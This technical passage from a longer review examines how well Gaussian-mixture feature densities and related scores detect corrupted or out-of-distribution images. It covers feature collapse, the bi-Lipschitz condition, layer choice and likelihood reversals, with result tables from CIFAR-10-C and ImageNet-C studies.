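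| 2 | 76.02 | 73.08 | 82.34 | 83.20 |
| 5 | 77.13 | 73.51 | 82.59 | 83.61 |
| 10 | 77.24 | 73.46 | 82.61 | 83.66 |
| 20 | 75.16 | 71.44 | 82.19 | 81.80 |

Ten components worked best on clean errors for both networks, and best or nearly best for detecting shifts. Any number from 2 to 10 would have worked almost as well, but 20 components lowered the average for shifts by about 2 points. A shortage of data probably didn't cause this drop, because 20 full-covariance components in eight dimensions have only 899 parameters. The extra components may instead have raised the density around unusual clean images, where OOD images also fall.

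In the main results, the mixture averaged 84.4% over the five kinds of shift on the ViT. The best individual detector, the last-layer Mahalanobis distance, averaged 77.6%, so the gain was 6.9 points. For the ResNet-50, the paper reports a gain of 4.0 points, but that figure doesn't use SHE, the strongest individual detector in the paper's results, as the baseline. SHE averaged 71.9% and the mixture 73.9%, a gain of 1.9 points.

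The mixture was more consistent across kinds of shift, but it was not the best at detecting corruptions. Its AUROC for corruptions on the ViT was 92.8%, below the 95.6% of the all-layer distance. On the ResNet-50 it was 90.6%, slightly below that of the energy score. The all-layer distance did much worse than the mixture on photographs containing several classes, with an AUROC of 26.1% on the ViT compared with 73.3%.

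The mixture's consistency is useful to an engineer who does not know which shift to expect or which detector suits the network, but computing all eight scores made inference more than ten times slower. The fast version added only 19% to 25% to the running time and had an AUROC of about 91.6% for corruptions on both networks.

### The mixture density on CIFAR-10-C

In 2021, as part of their work on Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), Mukhoti and colleagues directly tested how well the density of a feature mixture detects corrupted images. They trained Wide-ResNet-28-10, ResNet-50, ResNet-110 and DenseNet-121 networks on CIFAR-10 with spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch differences between inputs. They then fitted their class-labelled mixture to the output of the last convolutional layer and used the density to separate the CIFAR-10 test images from CIFAR-10-C.

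The plots compare this density with three other scores. The first is the entropy of the softmax probabilities, which is high when the network spreads its probability over many classes. The second is the same entropy computed from the averaged predictions of five separately trained networks (a deep ensemble). The third comes from SNGP, which replaces the network's last layer with a Gaussian process so that uncertainty grows with distance from the training data.

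For each network, Mukhoti and colleagues plotted AUROC, averaged over all corruption types, against severity. The appendix plots each type separately. They report that the mixture density did better than the other methods that run a single network once, on all four architectures, and often matched the ensemble, which runs five networks.

The paper gives these results only as curves. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration* (Tian, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports numbers for the Wide-ResNet-28-10, obtained with DDU's official code. The table gives the average AUROC over five runs, in percent, with CIFAR-10 as the clean data.

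| Score | CIFAR-10-C | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 70.6 | 93.7 | 88.9 |
| Energy | 70.6 | 94.4 | 88.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 68.4 | 99.2 | 87.3 |
| Mixture density, ordinary training | 75.7 | 99.2 | 87.3 |
| Mixture density, DDU training | 76.0 | 97.1 | 90.7 |

The mixture density was about 5 points better than softmax confidence and energy at detecting corruptions, but it still ranked a random corrupted image as more normal than a random clean one about a quarter of the time. With the same ordinary network, it almost never made this mistake with images from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Results on SVHN alone would therefore have greatly overstated the detector's ability to detect corruptions.

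DDU's training method made no measurable difference on CIFAR-10-C. Tian and colleagues report 76.0% for DDU with zero spread over five runs, which suggests that they rounded each run to a whole percent. The 0.3-point gap is smaller than that rounding.

The cause of the 7-point gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the mixture density on CIFAR-10-C is unclear. It could be the layer, the type of score or an inconsistency between experiments. Tian and colleagues state that they fitted the Mahalanobis detector to the logits, for numerical stability, and the DDU density to the features. But on SVHN and CIFAR-100, the distance and the density from the ordinary network have the same AUROC to two decimal places, which would be surprising if the two scores used different layers.

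### How detection changes with severity

Tian and colleagues also give results for motion blur at each severity, but for a different kind of score, the largest logit minus the average logit, which is low when no class stands out. They computed it for an ordinary network and for one they had modified to respond more strongly to changes in the input. The table gives the AUROC and the share of blurred images caught at the threshold that accepts 95% of clean images, both in percent.

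| Severity | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, modified | Caught, ordinary | Caught, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.7 | 66.9 | 10.4 | 13.3 |
| 2 | 68.4 | 77.9 | 17.6 | 25.2 |
| 3 | 74.3 | 85.8 | 26.1 | 40.7 |
| 4 | 74.3 | 85.8 | 26.0 | 40.7 |
| 5 | 78.7 | 91.1 | 33.7 | 56.5 |

Detection improved with severity, except that levels 3 and 4 were equally hard. At severity 1, even the modified network caught only 13% of blurred images while falsely flagging 5% of clean ones. At severity 5, it still missed 43% of blurred images, although its AUROC looks strong.

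This score is the length of the feature vector multiplied by a term that depends on its direction. In the modified network, length alone did about as well as the full score, and its AUROC rose from 67.0% at severity 1 to 91.3% at severity 5. Blurred images tended to have shorter feature vectors. Normalising the features would discard this signal, but without normalisation, short vectors can have Mahalanobis distances in the normal range. Müller and Hein's experiments tested new content, so they don't show which choice is better for corruptions.

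More recent work finds the same trend with severity inside the network. In *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie*, Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao (2026) introduce Drift-TTA, which corrects a network's features when its inputs are corrupted. They average the features over the image after each block of a vision model and call the resulting sequence a hidden trajectory. They compare trajectories with two numbers. The first is the average step length between blocks divided by the straight-line distance from start to finish, so a straight path through 12 blocks would score 1/12 and a winding one more. The second is the equivalent measure for angles.

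In plots of these two numbers, clean and corrupted images were farther apart at higher severities for every model tested. Sabour and colleagues also measured how far each corrupted image's features lay from those of its clean original, relative to the typical length of clean features. They averaged this drift over the layers of a ViT and compared it with the classifier's error rate for each of the 75 combinations of 15 corruption types and five severities. The correlation was 0.73 on CIFAR-100-C and 0.78 on ImageNet-C.

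Drift and error both rise with severity, which could by itself produce a correlation between them. Sabour and colleagues therefore subtracted the average for each severity level from both. The correlation fell to 0.63 on CIFAR-100-C (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.83) and 0.53 on ImageNet-C (0.19 to 0.77). So at a given severity, the corruption types that move features farther also tend to cause more errors.

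Drift-TTA uses no mixture density, and the separation result comes from plots, with no detection AUROC. A monitor could not measure drift this way, because it has no clean original of the incoming image. A large drift also does not guarantee a low density, since features can move far and still land where clean features are common. Still, the result suggests that the trend with severity comes from the features rather than from one particular score.

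### What averages and severity 5 conceal

Averaging over corruption types at each severity is standard practice for CIFAR-10-C, according to *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention*, because it separates the effect of severity from the peculiarities of each type. If every type has the same number of images and the clean images are the same throughout, the average AUROC is the probability that a corrupted image of a randomly chosen type scores higher than a random clean one.

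Some types of corruption will be more common than others in a deployed camera's images. In BROAD, the all-layer distance on the ResNet-50 had an average AUROC of 89.4% over four equally common corruptions. If 85% of the corrupted images were too bright and each of the other three types made up 5%, the AUROC would fall to 77.1%.

The differences between corruptions are larger at a fixed threshold. Suppose clean and corrupted scores follow bell curves with the same spread, and the threshold accepts 95% of clean images. In this example, the AUROC of 99.5% for noise would mean catching about 98% of the noisy images, while the 74.0% for brightness would mean catching only about 23% of the bright ones. This approximation is fairly close for the modified network's motion-blur results, where it gives 60% at severity 5 and the measured share was 56.5%.

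An average over severities can be just as misleading. For the same network and blur, AUROC averages 81.5% over the five severity levels but ranges from 66.9% to 91.1%. Testing only at severity 5 would give the highest value and little information about how well the score detects mild blur.

Severity 5 also includes cases where the classifier has almost completely failed. Under Gaussian noise, the ResNet-50 in BROAD was only 5.7% accurate, and even softmax confidence had an AUROC of 95%. A monitor may be more useful at intermediate severities, where the classifier still gets many images right and its failures are less obvious. However, results are not always best at severity 5, because a corruption that makes features look more normal, as snow did at the ViT's first block, could become harder to detect as it gets stronger.

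Another gap is that none of BROAD's four corruptions comes from the digital family, which includes reduced contrast. In the ImageNet-C results of Sabour and colleagues, reduced contrast was the most damaging of the 15 corruption types. At severity 5, a ViT's accuracy was 32.6% under reduced contrast, compared with 77.6% under brightness changes. Low contrast may also weaken a network's activations and so make images score as more normal, but BROAD's average provides no evidence on this.

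## When does the network hide a corruption from the mixture?

The mixture's score depends only on the features, so a corrupted image and a clean one with the same features get the same score, however well the mixture fits the clean data. A more flexible density model fitted to the same features has the same limit.

Networks rarely discard a change completely, but they often shrink it. Suppose one feature is the average of 100 pixels and has variance 1 on clean images. Adding independent noise of variance 1 to every pixel and brightening every pixel by 1 both produce an average squared change of 1 per pixel. Most of the noise cancels in the average, so it adds only 1/100 to the feature's variance and raises the expected NLL by 0.01 / 2 = 0.005. Brightening moves the feature by 1 and raises the expected NLL by 1² / 2 = 0.5, a hundred times as much.

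A different feature can reverse this. Suppose the network also averages the pixels with alternating plus and minus signs. The brightness shift cancels, while the noise again adds a variance of 0.01. Neighbouring pixels in clean photographs usually have similar values, so the clean variance of this feature might be only 0.0001, and the noise would then raise the expected NLL by 50. But a classifier may not learn to compute such a feature, since it carries little information about what the photograph shows.

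Real networks also apply nonlinear steps before they average, such as a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If 100 values are zero on a clean image, noise of variance 1 makes their plain average fluctuate around zero by about 0.1. With a ReLU before the averaging, only the positive half of the noise remains, and the average rises to about 0.4. This may partly explain why noise was the easiest corruption for the last-layer distance to detect in BROAD, even though averaging hides noise so well in the simple example.

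### Feature collapse

Feature collapse occurs when a network maps OOD inputs to the same region of feature space as clean inputs. Ordinary training allows this because the features only need to keep information that helps predict labels. Postels, Segu and colleagues write in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) that collapse makes detection from high-level features impossible. That is right if the collapse is complete, but a partial collapse may only weaken the signal.

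Test accuracy does not reveal the problem. In *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022), two small networks trained on a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents performed equally well, but one of them produced strongly correlated features for the two classes.

Mukhoti and colleagues point out that there is no collapse if the densities of clean and OOD inputs do not overlap, but that an overlap does not prove collapse because it can have other causes. For example, a badly fitted mixture can make the densities overlap.

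### The bi-Lipschitz condition

One proposed remedy is to make the network roughly preserve distances. For any two inputs x₁ and x₂, the bi-Lipschitz condition requires

K_L d_I(x₁, x₂) ≤ d_F(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ K_U d_I(x₁, x₂),

where f(x) is the feature vector, d_I measures distance between inputs, d_F measures distance between features, and K_L and K_U are positive constants. The lower bound makes the network sensitive, so different inputs cannot have the same features. The upper bound makes it smooth, so a small change to the input cannot move the features far.

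Residual connections and spectral normalisation together enforce the condition. A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so the block computes x + g(x). The copy of x preserves differences between inputs unless g cancels them. Spectral normalisation limits how much g can stretch distances by rescaling each layer's weights according to the most they can stretch any vector. If g stretches distances by at most a factor c, and c is below 1, g is too weak to cancel the differences, and the whole block multiplies distances by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c.

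The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With ten blocks and c = 0.5, the network could shrink one difference about 1,000-fold and stretch another 58-fold. The Mahalanobis distance does not change when every feature is multiplied by the same constant, so only the ratio of the two bounds matters. In this example, one change to an image could move the features up to 59,000 times as far as another change of the same size.

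Common implementations do not guarantee even this much. In their experiments on handwritten digits, Mukhoti and colleagues set the limit on each layer to 3, which is too high to guarantee any lower bound. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) notes that SNGP normalises only the convolutions. The batch normalisation layers between them rescale each channel and could stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12.

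Standard ResNets also lose information where they reduce the image's resolution, because the shortcut there keeps only the top-left pixel of each 2-by-2 patch. Mukhoti and colleagues made it average all four pixels instead, so every pixel has an effect. Averaging still cuts the variance of independent noise to a quarter.

The condition cannot hold for every possible image if the network outputs fewer features than the image has pixel values, because some different images must then have the same features. At best it holds for the images that matter in practice. It also depends on how one measures distance between images. The usual measure is the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. By this measure, the noise and the brightness shift in the averaging example are equally large.

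Smoothness can make detection harder. A mildly corrupted image is close to its original in pixel space, so a small upper bound keeps their features close too. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* adds that a smaller upper bound concentrates features around their mean, which worsens collapse.

### Does the constraint improve detection?

Mukhoti and colleagues first compared three networks trained on handwritten digits, some deliberately ambiguous, with Fashion-MNIST as the OOD data. The class-labelled mixture had an AUROC of 71.4% on features from LeNet, a small early network, and 89.0% on features from VGG-16, a larger network without residual connections. It reached 99.9% on features from a ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation. Softmax entropy had an AUROC between 83% and 84% for all three networks.

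They also trained networks on ImageNet and tested them on ImageNet-O, a difficult collection of images from classes outside ImageNet. The table gives the AUROC in percent. The last column measures how much three separately trained networks disagree.

| Network | Softmax entropy | Energy | Mixture density | Disagreement of three networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 50.7 | 53.9 | 59.4 | 55.5 |
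| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 50.4 | 54.9 | 63.2 | 58.0 |
| VGG-16 | 50.5 | 51.2 | 51.7 | 56.6 |

The density was the best score on both residual networks but barely better than chance on VGG-16. Feature collapse in VGG-16 could explain this, but so could the networks' differences in depth, size and number of features, and even the best result is weak.

The ablations on CIFAR-10 help to separate these explanations. The table again gives the AUROC in percent.

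| Network and score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet, density | 96.1 | 90.9 | 90.6 |
| Wide-ResNet with spectral normalisation, density | 97.9 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| VGG-16, density | 89.3 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| VGG-16 with spectral normalisation, density | 89.6 | 86.4 | 86.6 |
| Wide-ResNet, softmax entropy | 94.4 | 89.4 | 88.4 |
| VGG-16, softmax entropy | 85.8 | 82.5 | 83.1 |

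Spectral normalisation made little difference, so Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that most of the benefit comes from the residual connections. The last two rows weaken this argument. Without spectral normalisation, VGG-16 trailed the Wide-ResNet on SVHN by 7 percentage points with the density score and by 9 with softmax entropy. The gap was also larger with softmax entropy on the other two datasets, so VGG-16 may be worse at detection whatever the score.

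Networks trained on CIFAR-100 give more support to the collapse explanation. On SVHN, VGG-16 trailed by 12 points when scored by density and by less than 1 when scored by softmax entropy. Spectral normalisation also raised the Wide-ResNet's density AUROC on Tiny ImageNet from 78.1% to 83.1%, though it changed nothing on SVHN. None of these ablations used corruptions. On CIFAR-10-C, Tian and colleagues got almost the same AUROC from a Wide-ResNet with and without DDU's training.

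In later tests, the constraint has mostly helped less than its motivation suggests. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann, 2023) compared networks without constraints, with residual connections alone, and with the full bi-Lipschitz constraint. The full constraint reduced collapse in toy examples, mostly because of the residual connections. It improved detection on simple tasks such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, but not significantly on CIFAR-100 or on Camelyon, a dataset of tissue images. Training the network to reconstruct its input, another proposed remedy, did not prevent collapse.

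Postels and colleagues varied the strength of the constraint and found no strong relationship with either OOD detection or calibration. They suspect this is because the constraint relies on pixel distances, which mean little for images. They also tested how well uncertainty scores separate correct predictions from wrong ones on CIFAR-10-C, which is a different task from detecting the corruption. Their version of DDU had an AUROC of 67.3%, and softmax entropy had 78.2%.

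In *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, Yoon and Kim (2024) tested corruption detection with one Gaussian per class, fitted to the features of a spectrally normalised VGG-16. They multiplied the classifier's logits by the rescaled log-density, so an unusual input gets a less confident prediction. Averaged over 19 corruption types, the AUPR rose from 57.9% at severity 1 to 77.7% at severity 5. Softmax confidence scored 56.4% and 75.0%, so the gain was at most 2.7 points. In their ablation with other datasets, spectral normalisation helped only slightly. On a VGG-16, it provides smoothness without the sensitivity that residual connections add.

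### Encoders that respond to different shifts

The choice of network can matter far more than these constraints. Bhuyan (2026), in *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used CIFAR-10 as the clean data and fitted diffusion models to its features from three pretrained encoders: CLIP, a ResNet-50 and DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels. These diffusion models learn to remove noise from feature vectors and can then compute their likelihood. Because they are not Gaussian mixtures, the results do not transfer directly to a Gaussian mixture.

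Bhuyan also tested whether clean data can predict which shifts an encoder will detect, using two diagnostics:

- η² is the share of the variance in clean log-likelihoods that the class of the image explains. A high value should predict good detection of new classes.
- Δμ is the average drop in log-likelihood when clean images are blurred and made noisy. A high value should predict good detection of corruptions.

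Bhuyan fitted two models per encoder, one to the raw features and one to features rescaled to unit variance. For each encoder, the table shows the model from the main comparison. The last four columns give the AUROC in percent, and the final one uses the distance to the nearest clean training features (k-NN) instead of the density.

| Encoder | η² | Δμ | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C, k-NN |
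|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.096 | 282 | 84.1 | 97.7 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| DINOv2 | 0.154 | 93 | 96.4 | 86.8 | 56.9 | 86.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.109 | 4,171 | 77.0 | 76.2 | 98.1 | 93.6 |

DINOv2 was the best encoder for detecting new classes but nearly useless for detecting corruptions. Its FPR95 on CIFAR-10-C was 95.7%, about what random scores would give. The ResNet-50 was better at detecting corruptions and worse at detecting new classes. Bhuyan attributes the difference to DINOv2's training, which is designed to produce features that stay the same when an image is corrupted.

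This cannot be the whole explanation, because nearest-neighbour distance on the same DINOv2 features had an AUROC of 86.7% (the k-NN column). The features still contained a good deal of information about the corruptions, and the diffusion model failed to use it. A Gaussian mixture might do better or worse than the diffusion model here. An engineer with some corrupted examples can check whether the features or the mixture is at fault by training a small classifier to tell clean features from corrupted ones. If the classifier succeeds on new images and the mixture fails, the mixture is the problem. If both fail, the features have probably lost the information.

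Δμ ranked the six fitted models perfectly by how well they detected corruptions, and η² had a rank correlation of 0.77 with detection of new classes. But the two versions of each encoder behaved so similarly that there are only three independent cases, and three encoders would fall in the right order by luck one time in six. The probe also uses blur and noise, which are among the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, and Bhuyan cautions that it may not predict the response to weather or sensor faults. Even so, measuring the effect of a few simulated corruptions takes little compute, and dividing the change in score by the spread of clean scores would make it comparable across networks.

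Bhuyan applied a Mahalanobis detector, which is closer to a Gaussian mixture, to a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, and it also reached 98.1% on CIFAR-10-C. Tian and colleagues found only 68% to 76% for similar scores. But softmax confidence also did much better in Bhuyan's test (91.5%) than in theirs (70.6%), so the two tests probably differed in difficulty.

To cover every kind of shift, Bhuyan converts each encoder's score to a p-value and uses the smallest. The combination had an AUROC of at least 94% on new classes, house numbers, textures and corruptions. Adding an encoder requires a stricter threshold for the others. With three independent scores and a total false alarm rate of 5%, each can flag only about 1.7% of clean images. An encoder that doesn't help detect a shift therefore makes detection somewhat worse. Removing DINOv2 raised the AUROC on corruptions from 96.1% to 97.2%, while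 removing the ResNet-50 lowered it to 83.4%.

### Matching the score to the features

Even when the features retain the change, a feature-based score may not detect it best. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores on a VGG-13 trained from scratch and a fine-tuned ViT, using three training methods for the VGG-13 and four training datasets. For each setting, they identified the scores that were statistically indistinguishable from the best.

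On the VGG-13, energy and the largest logit were the strongest scores when the OOD images resembled the training data. As the images became less similar, scores based on the geometry of the features, such as an input's distance to the decision boundaries, did better. On the ViT, the best scores often measured how much of a feature vector lies outside the main directions of the clean data. The Mahalanobis distance rarely ranked among the best scores. Normalising the features, as Müller and Hein recommend, improved it in 93% of comparisons on the VGG-13 and 61% on the ViT, but rarely enough to reach the top group. On ImageNet, though, the normalised distance was the best score in 34% of cases, more often than any other.

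Discarding low-variance directions with PCA also helped the Mahalanobis distance on the convolutional networks in 50 of 64 comparisons. Kamoi and Kobayashi found the opposite for a ResNet, which is another reason to test the choice on the network being used.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate these differences to neural collapse, the tendency of training features to gather tightly around their class means, with the means spread evenly apart. This is different from feature collapse. Measurements of neural collapse on VGG-13 networks predicted good shortlists of scores for ResNet-18 networks, without any OOD data from the ResNets. But on ImageNet models, the predicted shortlists were about as good as random ones of the same size. All the OOD images came from other datasets, so the comparison does not show which scores are best for corruptions.

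### Robustness and detection pull in opposite directions

Engineers often train classifiers on artificially corrupted images so that the predictions stay correct. Ideally, the features would not change at all under the corruption, and a mixture fitted to them could not detect it. If training only halves a feature's response to a corruption while its clean variance stays the same, the expected rise in NLL still falls to a quarter.

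A missed corruption is harmless if the classifier's answer is still right and nothing else depends on the image quality, but it matters if the test is also supposed to reveal a dirty lens. A missed corruption is dangerous when it removes the information needed for the right answer but leaves the features looking ordinary, for example when the network gives a blurred cat the features of a typical dog.

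Charpentier and colleagues found that their bi-Lipschitz constraint could improve detection but made predictions worse on shifted data, including CIFAR-10-C. They explain this with the example of a network trained on black-and-white digits. The network doesn't need colour to classify those digits, and forcing it to represent colour adds an irrelevant signal that can cause errors on coloured digits.

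They also pretrained networks on images with added Gaussian noise. For one of their two methods, the detection score fell from 81.7% without noise to 79.4% with mild noise and 74.9% with strong noise. This is only weak evidence that robustness harms detection, because accuracy fell too and the OOD inputs were other datasets rather than noisy images.

Neural collapse appears to involve a similar trade-off. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier report that Harun and colleagues controlled the degree of collapse during training and found that more collapse improved OOD detection but hurt generalisation to new data.

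### The case for earlier layers

A network's early layers can be sensitive to noise that its later layers remove, so the network can be both sensitive and robust, at different layers. If each layer depends only on the one before, a later layer cannot contain any information about the corruption that an earlier layer lacks.

Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, looked for the most useful layers in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 by applying the energy formula to the outputs of every layer instead of only to the logits. Several layers did better than the logits on CIFAR-10-C, and the initial layers looked especially promising. For new classes, later layers tended to work best.

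These results depend on knowing the OOD data in advance. Some layers gave OOD images lower energy than clean ones, and Guglielmo and Masana reported whichever direction worked. Choosing the best layer using the OOD data raised the average AUROC on similar datasets such as CIFAR-100 from 87.6% to 90.3%. When they combined all the layers without that knowledge, the best of three methods reached only 85.1%, worse than the logits alone.

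Fitting the mixture to an earlier layer, which retains more information about the input, does not always help. Early layers respond strongly to differences between clean photographs, such as colour and texture, and these can mask a mild corruption. Their output is also large, and averaging it over positions to shrink it can cancel noise, just as averaging pixels does. In BROAD, scores from the first block of the ViT ranked snowy images as more normal than clean ones.

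Averaging distances over several layers avoids having to choose one, and it worked well on BROAD's corruptions. *TrustMix* (2026) reports that in deeper networks the average over blocks gives a better signal than the last layer. Learning a weight for each layer can work even better if examples of the expected shift are available, but the weights may not suit other shifts. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) found that the learned weights were higher for shallow layers on some medical images, intermediate layers on others, and deep layers on ImageNet.

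A distance computed only from last-layer features can rank corrupted inputs as more normal than clean ones. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) applied the Mahalanobis distance to features from the end of a network that classifies recordings of brain activity. The distance detected shuffled channels and resampled signals better than scores based on the network's predictions did. But when a filter removed the slow waves from the recordings, the distance did worse than chance, with an AUROC consistently below 50%.

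## Why can a shifted input score as more likely than clean data?

The check works only if corruption lowers the fitted density at an input's features, but sometimes corruption raises that density, as it did for the snowy images and filtered brain recordings described earlier. Feature collapse alone would not do this, because if corrupted inputs had the same features as clean ones, the AUROC would be 50%. An AUROC far below 50% means the corrupted features are different but lie where the fitted density is higher.

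### Density and the typical set

Suppose clean features follow a single Gaussian in 100 dimensions, with mean zero and variance 1 in every direction. The score of a feature vector z is then

NLL(z) = 91.9 + ½‖z‖²,

where ‖z‖ is the norm. The score is lowest at the mean, yet clean samples almost never fall near the mean. Their squared norm is a sum of 100 terms that each average 1, so it averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. A typical clean NLL is therefore about 142.

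Samples rarely fall near the peak because the region around it has so little volume. A thin shell at distance 5 from the mean has about 2 × 10¹⁶ times the density of an equally thin shell at distance 10, but the outer shell has about 6 × 10²⁹ times the volume, so far more samples land in it. Nearly all samples fall in a region called the typical set, which here is a shell with a radius of about 10.

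Shrinking a typical sample by 20% lowers its squared norm from about 100 to 64 and its NLL by 18, so it scores as more normal than before. But 64 is about 2.5 standard deviations below the average, and only about one clean sample in 500 has a squared norm that low.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposes this as the reason image models sometimes assign higher likelihood to OOD inputs than to clean data. Its example is a Gaussian centred on a plain grey image. Plain grey is the most likely image under this model, but no sample from the model looks like it.

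The same calculation works for a whole set of corrupted inputs. If clean features have covariance C, and corrupted features have covariance S and a mean displaced by m, the average NLL changes by

½ tr(C⁻¹(S − C)) + ½ mᵀC⁻¹m.

The first term is negative when corrupted features vary less than clean ones. Reducing the standard deviation of all 100 features by 20% makes it ½ × 100 × (0.64 − 1) = −18. The second term is never negative, and shifting the mean by a Mahalanobis distance of 6 makes it ½ × 6² = +18. A corruption that did both would leave the average score unchanged.

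### Reversed likelihoods in pixel models

Nalisnick and colleagues found the reversal in 2018 in other pairs of datasets besides CIFAR-10 and SVHN. A Glow model trained on Fashion-MNIST assigned a higher likelihood to handwritten digits, at 1.83 bits per dimension, than to its own test images, at 2.96 (fewer bits mean a higher likelihood). A model trained on ImageNet assigned higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN than to ImageNet. But a model trained on SVHN assigned a lower likelihood to CIFAR-10 than to SVHN. Images of a single constant colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.59 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model. Averaging five separately trained models made almost no difference.

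Their explanation is close to the first term of the formula above. SVHN and CIFAR-10 have roughly the same average pixel values, but SVHN has less variance in all three colour channels (49.6 against 61.9 in one of them, summed over pixels). SVHN therefore "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, nearer the peak of the density. To test this, they moved every pixel value towards mid-grey, much as the contrast corruption in ImageNet-C does, and the likelihood of both datasets rose. The derivation is approximate and assumes equal means and a restricted type of flow.

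*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* shows how flows learn to rely on the similarity of neighbouring pixels. A common type of flow repeatedly hides part of the image and predicts it from the rest, and better predictions give a higher likelihood. A flow trained on pictures of clothing could also predict the hidden pixels of handwritten digits from their neighbours. Hiding half of the image at a time did not solve the problem, because early layers learned to copy information about one half into the other. Limiting how much detail the prediction networks could pass on helped more. The clothing model then assigned digits a lower likelihood than clothing, though a model trained on faces still assigned SVHN a slightly higher likelihood than faces.

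The paper also proves that one can make any bounded density arbitrarily high at a finite set of OOD inputs without changing it at any training example. Maximising the likelihood of clean data therefore does not determine which other inputs get a low density; that depends on the shapes the model can easily take.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even a perfect density would not settle which inputs are abnormal. Changing coordinates divides the density at each point by how much the change stretches space there, which can reverse the ranking of two inputs. Suppose the logarithm of a feature follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. An input whose logarithm is 1 then has a higher density than one whose logarithm is −2 if density is computed over the logarithm (0.24 versus 0.05), but a lower density if it is computed over the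 feature itself (0.09 versus 0.40).

| Input | Density of the logarithm | Density of the feature itself |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm −2 (feature 0.14) | 0.054 | 0.399 |
| Logarithm 1 (feature 2.72) | 0.242 | 0.089 |

The first input is more unusual on the logarithmic scale and the second on the original scale, although both columns describe the same data. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable invertible transformation can produce almost any ranking of inputs by density. It can even swap the densities of a normal and an abnormal input without changing the overall distribution.

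### Which explanations apply to features?

The typical-set argument applies directly, because every component of the mixture is a Gaussian. What matters is whether corruption brings features closer to a component's mean, and shrinking a feature vector towards zero need not do that. Suppose a corruption multiplies 100 features by 0.8, and the class mean is at Mahalanobis distance m from the origin. The average squared distance to that mean changes from 100 to

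64 + 0.04m².

The distance falls if m is below 30 and rises if it is above 30. Networks should therefore be less vulnerable if their classes lie far from the origin relative to the spread within each class. The small-norm images that Müller and Hein found to score as clean are a practical example of this problem.

A Gaussian mixture does not predict neighbouring pixels, so the explanation based on that prediction does not apply to it. The proof about altering densities does, but a mixture with a few broad components cannot easily have high density at arbitrary points. Its density eventually falls in every direction away from its means.

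Only some changes of coordinates can alter which inputs score as more likely. Applying an invertible linear transformation to all the features and refitting a mixture with full or tied covariances changes every score by the same constant, so the ranking stays the same. Nonlinear changes, such as taking logarithms, can alter the ranking. Le Lan and Dinh argue that this problem also affects learned features, even if those features contain only relevant information. However, their proofs use transformations designed to produce bad rankings, so the proofs don't show how often ordinary networks do.

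*The Signal in the Noise* cites a rival explanation from Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, who blame the reversals on estimation error instead of typicality. Le Lan and Dinh note that this conclusion assumes clean and OOD data never overlap, in which case a perfect model would give every OOD input a density of zero. They object that even slight Gaussian noise makes the two overlap. The objection is especially strong for mild corruption, since a slightly blurred photograph could easily have been in the clean data.

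### Noise and blur have opposite effects

Viviers and colleagues measured how the direction of the error depends on the corruption. Their 2024 detector, CovariateFlow, splits each image into a slightly blurred version and the fine detail that the blur removes. A flow models the density of the detail given the blurred version. This design suits corruptions that change fine detail but not content.

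They trained the flow on clean images only and compared three scores:

- The likelihood score flags images with a low likelihood.
- The gradient score measures how steeply the log-likelihood changes around the image. Viviers and colleagues call it "typicality", but it is different from the two-sided test that Nalisnick and colleagues proposed under that name.
- The combined score measures how far the log-likelihood and the gradient each are from their clean averages, in standard deviations, and adds the two distances. It therefore flags likelihoods that are unusually high as well as unusually low.

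The table gives the AUROC in percent on ImageNet200-C, which applies the 15 standard corruptions to 64-by-64-pixel images from 200 ImageNet classes. Each figure is an average over the five severities.

| Corruption | Likelihood | Gradient | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 77.9 | 22.9 | 75.5 |
| Impulse noise | 82.0 | 20.2 | 77.0 |
| Defocus blur | 4.9 | 77.5 | 81.1 |
| Motion blur | 7.4 | 74.1 | 76.4 |
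| Contrast | 0.3 | 84.4 | 91.4 |
| Fog | 2.3 | 78.3 | 84.9 |
| JPEG compression | 12.4 | 69.2 | 69.3 |
| Snow | 26.4 | 59.1 | 51.8 |
| Brightness | 38.7 | 57.8 | 54.9 |
| All 15 types | 25.5 | 61.8 | 72.3 |

Noise lowered the likelihood, while blur, fog and reduced contrast raised it. The likelihood score almost never ranked a low-contrast image as more unusual than a clean one. The gradient score had the opposite bias. The combined score detected both groups reasonably well, but was still close to useless for snow and brightness.

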